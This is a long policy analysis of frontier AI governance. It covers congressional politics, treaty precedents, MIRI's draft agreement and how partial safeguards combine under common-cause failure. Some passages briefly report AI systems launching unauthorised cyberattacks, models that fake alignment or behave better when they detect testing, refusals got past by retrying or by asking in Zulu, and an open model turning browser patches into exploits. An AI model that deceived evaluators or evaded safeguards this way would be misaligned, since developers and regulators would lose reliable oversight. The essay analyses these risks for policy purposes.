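Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker of the House in January 2027, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Since then, according to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. A chair controls a committee's agenda and decides which bills reach a vote, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). A new panel would take away some of that power over AI.

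Several committees already have a claim to AI legislation. Energy and Commerce has the FRONTIER Act. FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'* calls the House science committee an "unavoidable venue" for major technology legislation, and its likely chair, Zoe Lofgren, names AI as one of her three legislative priorities. The investigations lawmakers have promised are just as scattered. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists inquiries into chip exports, Google's dealings with schools, and the contractors that supply surveillance tools to the Department of Homeland Security, and inquiries like these tend to lead to separate bills.

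An older forecast shows the limits of this reasoning. In *AI Regulation is Coming*, written while the EU's AI Act was in its final stages, Bill Whyman of the Center for Strategic and International Studies predicted a "patchwork quilt" for the United States and no broad national law for several years. He was right about both. But he expected most of the patches to come from federal agencies and executive orders, and thought a major law from a state such as California was less likely. The main executive order of that period was later rescinded, and California's SB 53 is now one of the most important American measures. Predicting a patchwork was easier than predicting where the patches would come from, and a reader could have learned little from the prediction about which dangers they would cover.

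Congress can override its committees after a shock. In 2002, a year after the September 11 attacks, it merged 22 agencies into the Department of Homeland Security. But the committees kept their authority over parts of the new department, and two years later the 9/11 Commission found that the department's leaders were appearing before 88 committees and subcommittees. Frontier AI may be an easier case, because a law on catastrophic risk needs to cover only a few companies and a few kinds of danger. Committee rivalry is a good reason to doubt that Congress will pass one law covering hiring software, chatbots and bioweapons, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it could pass a strong law on frontier models alone.

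### Fast technology and slow law

Ball explains that a rule based on training compute can quickly go out of date as algorithms and training methods change. He estimated in 2025 that better algorithms were raising efficiency by around 400 percent a year. If that means a fivefold gain, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 2 × 10²⁵ next year, which is below the threshold in every American frontier law. Ball also says that when developers began to get large improvements from extra training at the end of the process, many existing thresholds would have missed the resulting models, even though they were plainly at the frontier.

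Treaties are slower still. Cihon and his co-authors note that the Kyoto Protocol on climate took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26 percent. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree to a 38 percent cut. Leicht adds that governments may change their minds about what AI is for during the talks. The EU's AI Act started as a technical law about a marginal consumer issue. When AI became a matter of economic strategy, heads of government reopened compromises that their advisers had already made, and the act almost failed.

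But a broad law doesn't have to settle every detail in advance. The European Commission can bring new models under the EU's AI Act without new legislation, and the parties to the Montreal Protocol can tighten existing controls without another round of ratification. Ball himself proposes avoiding the problem by regulating frontier companies instead of individual models, since companies change more slowly.

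Ball objects to a central regulator more because of politics than because of speed. He argues that lawyers, doctors, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens would lobby it to hold the technology back, and that Congress might underfund it, as he says it has underfunded the office that enforces chip export controls. He would prefer governments to license competing private bodies and to protect developers who join one from lawsuits over misuse by customers. Someone could agree that a central regulator would work badly for the reasons Ball gives and still expect Congress to create one. Speed is also a problem for a patchwork, because California, New York and Illinois each have to update their own laws.

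### Four earlier regimes

The historical premise relies heavily on climate. Klein and Patrick cite climate governance as an example of a regime complex, with parts that include UN treaties, the World Bank and a network of cities. Robert Keohane and David Victor had explained its origins in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011). Governments tried to build one comprehensive regime but ended up with a loose set of narrower ones, because their interests differed, they were unsure what limits would cost and whether others would keep to them, and they gained too little from linking the separate problems. The 2015 Paris Agreement later brought in nearly every state by letting each choose its own target.

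Like climate change, AI involves differing interests and uncertainty. But almost every business and household causes greenhouse gas emissions, while only a few companies in a few countries train frontier models. Climate governance is therefore a poor guide to limiting frontier training, though it is a reasonable guide to governing AI in all its uses.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer in that respect, since it had only five parties. It capped the total battleship tonnage each could keep. Leicht argues that the treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the naval race and the United States had little need for more ships. It also helped that nobody could hide a battleship. The treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies then competed in cruisers. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

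Frontier AI also has few leaders, and the largest data centres are hard to hide. But governments lack the cost pressure they felt when paying for battleships, because private investors pay for most data centres. President Trump also sees the industry as an engine for the stock market, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Developers might respond to a limit on training runs as the navies did, by shifting their effort to whatever the limit left out.

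The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima. Nearly every state has joined, though India, Israel and Pakistan never did and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. States without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, while the five recognised nuclear powers keep theirs and promise only to negotiate about disarmament. The treaty is therefore a much stronger precedent for the United States and China agreeing to keep frontier models from everyone else than for their limiting themselves.

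Nuclear inspections work partly because making the material for a bomb takes large and unusual plants. Advanced chips could make AI inspections practical in a similar way, because very few factories can make them. But once a model exists, anyone with access can copy it, which is not true of enriched uranium. Leicht prefers a narrower example, the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. It dealt with one risk from one country, China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied, but the United States left it three years later.

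The Montreal Protocol on ozone comes closest to a comprehensive regime. Every member of the United Nations has ratified it. A few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and the largest were already working on substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries with the costs. AI production is similarly concentrated, and access to chips could provide the same leverage over countries that refuse to join. But unlike the chemical companies, which could sell substitutes, a developer that gave up a more capable model would have nothing of similar value to sell instead.

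These four cases are the ones that writers on AI happen to discuss, so they can't show how rare comprehensive regimes are. They leave out the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, which bans a whole class of weapons and sends inspectors to check. But that treaty opened for signature in 1993, 78 years after the first large gas attacks, so "late" seems to be the best-supported part of the premise. The cases also suggest that states accept comprehensive limits on something most readily when few actors control it, outsiders can see it, and states lose little by doing without it. Frontier AI has few producers and its largest training runs are fairly visible, but states would lose a great deal by doing without it.

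### Whether the obstacles will last

The forecasters are least sure about how long this will last. Cihon and his co-authors claim only that it holds "for now", and Ball thinks there may be "narrow windows of opportunity" for international cooperation. Leicht thinks agreements will come, but only in reaction to events, such as a cyberattack that frightens several governments at once or the spread of a dangerous system to a rogue group. He pictures exhausted leaders settling one urgent problem at a late-night summit. The result would be many small agreements and no treaty on AI as a whole.

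Over the past year, AI systems carried out cyberattacks that nobody had authorised, and several company leaders asked for more supervision. The US government responded with September's voluntary accord. This suggests that a shock of that size isn't enough to produce a broad law, though only a few months have passed. A disaster that killed thousands of people could have a very different effect, and the creation of the Department of Homeland Security shows that a law passed in a crisis can be broad.

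The outcome also depends heavily on how soon developers build catastrophically dangerous systems. A treaty that takes as long as Kyoto did would come too late if they build them within three years, but there would be time for one if they take twenty. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore be the most confident that governments will respond with a patchwork, though they are often the people who most want to avoid one.

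### The evidence of late 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Lau and colleagues give them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, and cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing "too fast". Reuters reported that month that OpenAI wanted mandatory national safety rules. The House has a new bipartisan caucus on AI safety. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press that she was more optimistic about a federal law than a year earlier.

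But a majority isn't enough to make law over the president's objection. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. Some Republicans have proposed slowing AI development, but nothing so far suggests that there are that many.

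The safest way to get Trump's signature would be to follow the White House's legislative framework of March 2026. According to the Associated Press, the White House used it to ask Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. A bill could do all of that without addressing catastrophic risk.

Democrats also disagree among themselves. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split in June between members who wanted to compromise with Republicans and members who wanted sweeping regulation. By December, lawmakers had not settled whether federal rules should override state ones. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human intelligence. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants Congress to pause advanced development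 and ban superintelligence, and said this "can't wait until 2027". The demands for a ban make it harder to dismiss comprehensive measures as fringe, but they could divide the votes that a more modest law would need.

The election may advance the patchwork of state laws more than it advances a federal law to replace them. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states. Lau and colleagues think that the states may move faster than Congress. Many of the winning candidates promised to act on data centres and digital surveillance, so the new state laws may well add no safeguards against catastrophe.

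Almost all the international evidence points to a patchwork. Gold (2026), in *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, reported in September that Ansari was gathering signatures for a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort. At a summit in Shenzhen in November, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and President Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this. Even if both sides honour the agreement, it covers only military uses of AI and does not limit the systems that either country may develop. Congress is also considering a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China, which is unlikely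 to increase Beijing's trust.

A worldwide patchwork therefore looks by far the most likely of the four outcomes over the next few years. Whether it will include a strong American law is much less certain, because a few dozen votes or one serious incident could decide it.

### MIRI's proposed agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, still thinks governments should aim for a comprehensive treaty. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The upper limit is a hundredth of California's threshold, and many existing models exceed it. Anyone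 with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it where inspectors could monitor it. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes violations harder to detect. People could keep using today's AI systems.

MIRI reasons that if a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, strict rules for most developers would not protect people from the one developer outside them. A patchwork might delay the danger, but it could not be a permanent solution. The draft is also meant for governments that don't trust each other. An inspector can count chips and check how heavily they are used without judging whether a laboratory's safety plan is any good.

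MIRI's draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. It therefore accepts much of the forecast as a description of the present, but disagrees with anyone who treats it as permanent. That objection is reasonable, since officials who are certain that a treaty is impossible won't prepare for one. Leicht, who is far more pessimistic, also wants proposals ready "in the drawer" for a crisis, but he thinks they should be narrow and modular, so that leaders can adopt one part without the rest. Governments could, for example, take a register of advanced chips from MIRI's draft.

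The ban on research is probably the hardest part to enforce, because a better training method, unlike a chip, can fit in a short document. Governments would have to watch what scientists were working on. Scher and colleagues recognise that if governments failed, improved algorithms would gradually make dangerous training possible below the limit.

Even counting the chips would be difficult at first. American officials spent months investigating whether Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, had smuggled restricted chips to China. Inspectors with access to both countries would have an easier job than export officials working from one, but they would still have to find hardware that companies had already sold. Nvidia has begun to require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are, in order to keep the chips out of China. A treaty could use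 the same kind of check.

### What would count against the forecast

A forecast of a treaty can't be proved wrong unless it has a deadline, because the treaty could always come later. January 2029 is a reasonable deadline because the next Congress and Trump's term both end that month.

The first test comes much sooner, in January 2027. House Democrats will formally settle any select committees in the rules they adopt that month, according to National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026). A committee on AI would weaken the premise about jurisdictions if it had the power to write legislation, but would change little if it could only hold hearings. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reports a similar proposal in the Senate, where the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, has not said whether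 he supports it.

Other events would be stronger evidence:

- Congress enacts a law that requires outside audits of frontier developers, covers models in internal use, and lets a federal body stop a model before release. The world would still have a patchwork, but the argument about slow and divided legislatures would have failed in its most important case.
- The United States and China publish a text that limits the training or capabilities of new models, even loosely.
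- Either government lets foreign inspectors into a data centre, or the two begin to share a register of advanced chips.
- Several chip-producing countries agree to supply only states that accept common safety rules, as the Montreal Protocol did with trade.

The forecast would also be wrong if very little regulation remained, as would happen if Congress overrode the state laws without imposing comparable federal duties and the EU suspended its rules for general-purpose models. New state laws, more signatures on the voluntary accord or another US–China hotline would not count against the forecast, since all of these would probably happen if the patchwork lasted.

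## How partial measures combine

How much protection partial measures give together depends on which dangers they address and whether they tend to fail at the same time. A lasting patchwork could therefore be nearly sufficient or nearly useless, and the number of measures in it isn't enough to tell which.

### Adding up the routes

A catastrophe could come about by several routes, such as misuse of a released model or loss of control inside a laboratory, and each route may have several layers of protection on it or none. The residual risk, which is what remains once every measure has had its effect, is a sum over the routes. For each route, take the chance in a given year that someone or something sets out on it, and multiply by the chance that every layer on it then fails:

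R = p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ

Here p is the yearly chance for a route and q is the chance that all of its layers fail. A route with no layers has a q of 1. If the layers fail independently of one another, q is the product of their separate failure rates. (Adding the routes counts a year with two catastrophes twice, but this makes almost no difference when the chances are small.)

Suppose there are only two routes to catastrophe. On route A, someone uses a released model to help make a pathogen. The yearly chance of a serious attempt is 1 percent, and three independent layers of protection each stop 90 percent of attempts. All three fail one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so route A adds 0.001 percent to the yearly risk. On route B, thieves steal a model that its developer uses only internally and cause a catastrophe with it. The yearly chance of this is 0.2 percent, and there are no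 layers to reduce it. The total yearly risk is 0.201 percent, nearly all of it from route B.

Suppose a legislature worried about pathogens adds a fourth layer to A, as good as the other three. The total falls to 0.2001 percent. Adding the same layer to B instead would have cut the total to about 0.021 percent, roughly a tenth of what it was before. Even a perfect defence of A would leave 0.2 percent. In 2026 most measures take effect when a developer releases a model, so another rule about release may help as little as the fourth layer on A.

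Nobody has reliable values of p for AI catastrophes, so the formula is more useful for deciding where to add the next layer than for estimating the overall danger. It also treats the chances as fixed, which is wrong for deliberate attacks because attackers who fail on A may try B. If one in ten of them did, B's yearly chance would rise from 0.2 to about 0.3 percent, raising the total too. Accidents don't shift between routes this way.

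### Failures with a shared cause

Multiplying the layers' failure rates gives the chance that they all fail only if they fail independently. Suppose a company's refusal training, input filter and output filter all rely on the same set of English examples. A request in Zulu might get past all three. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, defines it as several components failing from "shared root causes".

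The usual way to allow for common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain that the model splits each component's failures into a share β with a common cause and a share 1 − β without one. It assumes that a common cause disables every component at once.

On route A, each layer fails 10 percent of the time. If β is 10 percent, common causes account for 1 percentage point of that and independent causes for the other 9. The chance that all three layers fail is then about 1% + (9%)³, or 1.07 percent. That is more than ten times the 0.1 percent chance if all failures were independent, even though each layer still fails 10 percent of the time.

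A fourth layer of the same kind would lower the 1.07 percent to only about 1.01 percent, and no number of such layers could bring it below 1 percent. Halving β would lower it to about 0.59 percent. So once a route has two or three layers, removing a shared weakness usually helps more than adding another layer. But neither changes the total much while B stays open, because B accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the total, which is about 0.211 percent with the common causes included.

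The 10 percent is a guess, and for AI it may be too low. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, gives values of 0.5 to 5 percent for the controllers in such systems and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and for parts such as valves. Engineers get these values from a checklist of 37 questions, and Rausand and Lundteigen note that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary. An older checklist goes up to 30 percent for the worst designs. At that value, all three layers would fail about 3 percent of the time. AI safeguards consist of software, rules and people's judgement, and engineers have had much less practice at separating these than at separating pressure sensors.

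### The Swiss cheese model

The best-known illustration of this reasoning is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. As *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes it, each protection is a slice of cheese, and the holes are the conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

In a November 2025 update, the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, argued for combining AI safeguards because any one may fail. Developers use safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards to limit the damage from each failure. The review illustrates this with a Swiss cheese diagram, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. The safeguards include refusal training, filters, and watermarks that can help investigators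 after an incident.

The case for combining partial measures is strong where one company controls access to the model. A person who tricks the model into answering still has to get the answer past a filter, and the trick that works on the model may not work on the filter. Watermarks are weaker protection against catastrophe because they mainly help after the harm has happened. A filter on customers' requests does nothing about a model that escapes control while the company's own engineers are using it.

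The picture can also mislead. Most drawings scatter the holes at random, which suggests that each new slice multiplies the safety. Reason wrote that the holes open, close and move, and that earlier decisions by managers and designers create many of them. One bad decision can open a hole in every slice. An attacker, unlike an accident, can also try thousands of angles until something gets through. And a stack shows only one route, so a thick stack there doesn't show whether another route has any slices.

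### Two tests of independence

In the 1980s some engineers proposed having separate teams write the same critical program and deciding each answer by a vote among the versions. The Airbus A310 already ran two programs to control its slats and flaps. The method would be very reliable if separately written programs failed independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

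Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and a program was accepted only once it had passed 200 tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and checked the answers against a 28th program that had already been through several million tests.

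Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed at once. The students' schooling doesn't seem to explain this, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson examined first all appeared at both universities. Some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Others compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which goes wrong when the computer rounds numbers. The students made the same mistakes because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

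Redundancy still helped a great deal. An average program failed on about 700 of the million cases, and the paper's tables imply that an average pair failed together on about 13. Adding a second program therefore cut failures more than fiftyfold, though the cut would have been nearly two thousandfold if the programs had failed independently.

The experiment used one problem, short programs and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson said the result might not extend to other cases. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of the criticism misdescribed what they had done. Whatever the exact numbers, keeping people apart does not ensure that they make different mistakes, and Knight and Leveson advised against relying on chance for diversity. Designers of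 critical hardware already search for shared weaknesses and change their designs to remove them.

Dung and Mai asked a similar question about alignment techniques, which are ways of making an AI system act as its developers intend. In a theoretical comparison, they judged which of seven conditions could defeat each of seven techniques.

Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies train models today. In the first, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. In the second, another AI system does the rating, using written rules. In the third, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger one will pick up the intention behind imperfect instruction. Dung and Mai judge that all three could fail in five of the seven conditions:

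- the model's capabilities grow very large or jump suddenly
- the model learns early to pretend that it shares its developers' aims
- further training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in general
- judging an answer is about as hard as producing it
- good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations.

The third condition comes from experiments in which researchers produced the effect. Others, such as early and persistent pretence, are partly hypothetical.

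Dung and Mai think that debate and representation engineering would complement each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and alter the patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. At least one of the two techniques would hold up in every condition except the last. But nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model, or that the two can work together.

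These judgements are rough. For example, Dung and Mai mark one technique as safe from deception and collusion in their table but describe both as risks in their text. Two techniques can also share a weakness and still fail on different occasions, so a list of shared conditions doesn't give a value for β. The link they draw between shared weaknesses and cost is more persuasive. The techniques that share the most weaknesses are the cheapest, and companies in a race will tend to choose those. Competition may therefore leave several laboratories with the same weaknesses.

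### What AI safety measures have in common

Engineers distinguish the root cause of a common-cause failure from what Rausand and Lundteigen call the coupling factor, meaning whatever exposes several components to that cause. If two pressure sensors fail because the pipe they share clogs, the clog is the root cause and the shared pipe is the coupling factor. Their list of coupling factors includes shared staff, procedures, designs and locations. AI governance has counterparts to several of these, even when the measures come from different governments.

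The most widespread weakness these measures share is their dependence on what developers report. California's frameworks, New York's incident reports and much of the EU's documentation rely on information the company collects about its own model. If the company hides a dangerous capability, all of these can fail. They can also fail when the company is honest, because a model that notices it is being tested and behaves better than usual could mislead its developer, who would then repeat the error in every report based on that test. Some measures draw on other sources. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself, and employees in California can report what their employer leaves out.

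Even an outside evaluator may run the same tests as the developer. If the standard test for help with biological weapons leaves out an important step, the company, its auditor and the regulator could all pass the same dangerous model. Their results would look like three independent judgements, although all of them relied on the same test.

Few firms are likely to have the skill to audit a frontier developer, so one firm may audit several companies and miss the same flaw in all of them. Even separate auditors share a reason to go easy on their clients if the clients choose and pay them. Lee and Hedlin propose that an association or a government agency choose and pay the auditors instead. This would remove that motive, but if the single body chose badly, it could spoil every audit.

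The American frontier laws share a compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so if compute is a poor guide to danger, they will all miss the same models. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in January 2026, scored 148 on an index of general capability from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. That is close to the 150 of GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of the previous August. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, far below the American threshold and also below the EU's 10²⁵, though the European Commission can still designate smaller models. Epoch's estimate for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵, also below the American threshold, but Epoch calls that figure speculative.

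A single measure may have more than one of these connections, such as sharing an auditor with some measures and a test with others. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022) faced the same difficulty with software in digital control systems. In *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*, they adapted the beta-factor model so that one component could belong to several groups at once. Anyone counting the real layers in AI governance would have to group the measures in a similar way.

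Some measures that look like separate layers of protection are steps in a single layer. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would report an incident, and the Secretary of Commerce could then order it to stop using the model. If the Secretary can learn of the danger only from the report, both steps have to work. If each works 90 percent of the time, the pair would work 81 percent of the time. Someone who counted them as two independent layers, either of which would be enough, would calculate 99 percent.

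Rausand and Lundteigen note, however, that some industries avoid diversity because varied equipment is more complicated and leads to more maintenance mistakes. One shared test that misses 2 percent of dangerous models is slightly better than three independent tests that each miss 30 percent, because 2.7 percent would get past all three. Governments with few skilled testers may do better to build one good test first, as long as they keep looking for what it misses.

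### When one gap defeats the rest

The common objection to partial measures, that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, describes just one of several ways in which separate efforts can combine, as Hirshleifer (1983) showed in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. The result depends on the minimum effort when neighbours build sections of a flood wall around an island, because the lowest section determines how much water the wall keeps out. It depends on the total when countries cut their emissions, and on the maximum when several countries try to deflect an asteroid, because one success is enough.

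The economist Scott Barrett later sorted problems between states along the same lines. He added a class he called mutual restraint, where states have to agree on what not to do. *Weak Links, Good Shots* (2007) covers intermediate cases, where the lowest effort affects the outcome most but the other efforts also affect it.

Accidents are mostly a total-effort problem. Suppose ten developers each have a 0.1 percent yearly chance of losing control of a model with catastrophic results, for a combined risk of about 1 percent. If nine of them adopt safeguards that prevent 99 percent of such accidents, the combined risk falls to about 0.11 percent. Most of that comes from the tenth developer, but the other nine have still removed almost nine-tenths of the original risk.

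Protection against deliberate misuse depends heavily on the least protected model. Attackers who want help with a weapon need only one model, and they will look for the one with the weakest safeguards. If ten models are equally useful to them, safeguards on nine may do little more than delay them by a few hours. But attackers don't always know which model is least protected, and that model may also be less capable, so safeguards on the other nine still provide some protection.

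Technical fixes can work like deflecting an asteroid, in that one group's success can benefit everyone. If one laboratory found a cheap and reliable way to keep models under control and published it, every developer could use it, including those that no law covers.

MIRI argues for a global treaty because it sees superintelligence as a weakest-link problem, in which a system that escaped control in one country could kill people in all of them. In the accident example, too, a single accident is a catastrophe for everyone, yet safeguards at nine of the ten developers still removed most of the risk. MIRI's argument therefore depends on how likely disaster is at a developer that the rules don't cover, and MIRI and its critics disagree mostly about that probability. Covering the other developers achieves little beyond delay if the uncovered one is almost certain to build a superintelligence and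 lose control of it, but it achieves a great deal if the yearly chance of that is a tenth of a percent.

A single gap defeats the other safety measures when someone is able and likely to exploit it, could do as much harm that way as by the routes those measures guard, and would face no later safeguard that stops them. Safeguards that don't depend on any AI developer can still help when the developer's own are missing. For instance, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences, whichever AI model the customer has used.

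Hirshleifer was also fairly hopeful about incentives under a weakest-link rule. Nobody gains by leaving the work to others, because the lowest contribution sets the result for everyone. People shirk more under a best-shot rule, since each can wait for someone else to succeed. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found both patterns in experiments.

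The hopeful half may not carry over to AI, because it assumes that whoever contributes least also wants the result to be good. A developer that doubts the danger, or expects to profit by outpacing its rivals, may be content to remain the weakest link. The other half probably does carry over, which is a reason for governments to pay for shared research and testing that companies would rather leave to one another.

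### The few companies at the frontier

Defenders of partial measures can reply that only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so rules for those companies would close most of the gaps. Good evidence supports the claim that they are few. In data Epoch AI published in May 2026, the models scoring above 155 came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, whose weights anyone can download, scored 151.6. The margins of error overlap, but the leading companies are few and well known.

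Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, reach the level of the best closed models some months later. Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model and finding closed models that performed about as well when they came out. Britain's AI Security Institute made such a comparison in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and also had them attack simulated computer networks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as a closed model from February 2026 on the short tasks and one from November 2025 on the networks.

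*Open-weight models* lists Epoch AI's own estimates for hacking and for general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent comparison of general scores.

| Source | What it compares | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General capability, since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months on average |
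| AISI | Hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General scores | December 2026 | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Amazon Ergo |

Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones come from different tests and show no clear trend. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025, while Epoch's estimates of the lag in general capability rose slightly. Developers can train their models towards well-known public tests, which may make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. CAISI, the American testing centre, thought GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

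The lag may also grow. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimated lag of up to nine months for Chinese developers, because the United States has made it harder for them to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies have made it harder for them to copy American models' abilities by training on the models' answers. Both measures are partial, but a few extra months of lag would be a real benefit.

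Open weights also remove several layers at once. AISI points out that a developer can monitor users, filter requests and ban people only while it controls access to the model. Users with the weights can often undo refusal training too, though when DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal just by trying again a few times. Publishing the weights can therefore make nearly every safeguard in the International AI Safety Report's case for defence in depth fail together. Nobody can reverse publication, because people keep their copies. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported that, as of mid-2026, the White House's voluntary review of models for hacking risks did not cover open models.

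Rules for a few companies work much better against some dangers than others. If the main danger is that a company loses control of the most advanced model in the world, such rules cover most of it, at least until others reach the same level. If the main danger is that someone misuses a model once it passes a certain level of ability, safeguards at the frontier companies mostly delay it until an open model reaches that level. On present figures, that happens somewhere between three and nine months after the first closed model does.

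That time helps if defenders use it, for example to find and fix weaknesses in important software using the closed models. But a fix protects people only once they install it. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had taken security fixes that Mozilla had published in the Firefox browser's source code and turned them into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce.

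## How low the remaining risk should be

Even a good estimate of how much risk partial measures remove doesn't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers in other dangerous industries judge this using a reliability target, a stated limit on how often a safeguard or set of safeguards may fail. AI has no agreed target. Experts disagree about how large the risk is, and some doubt that acceptable risk should be expressed as a number.

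### What a target has to specify

A risk target such as "one in a million" needs a unit, because it could mean one in a million per year, per model or per use. If a regulator allows each new frontier model a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, and developers release 50 such models a year, the total risk is about 0.5 percent a year. A limit per use can understate the total risk even more. A filter that misses one dangerous request in a million would let one through about every 100 days if it received 10,000 dangerous requests a day.

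According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a limit also has to specify the harm, such as deaths above some number, and the period and territory in which it counts. The territory may have to be the whole world, because AI companies offer their services everywhere. A limit also needs a rule about which causes count. For example, it might include deaths in a cyberattack that a model helped carry out but exclude the hardship of workers whom AI has replaced.

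Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much AI increases dangers that existed before it. They would set this limit in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But a company could argue that its model adds almost no risk because a rival is about to release something just as dangerous. If every company reasons this way, they could all release dangerous models.

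Somebody also has to divide the total allowed risk. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches, used to set separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. It later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same. An AI limit would similarly have to be divided among routes and developers, and in a patchwork nobody has that job. Five governments could each allow a risk that looks small on its own without anyone adding up the total.

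It also matters who bears the risk. Airline passengers choose to fly, but an AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used AI and had no say in how companies built it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in February 2026 that governments were letting companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Bove 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the companies.

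### How yearly risk adds up

If the chance of a catastrophe in any one year is p, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through T years is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^T

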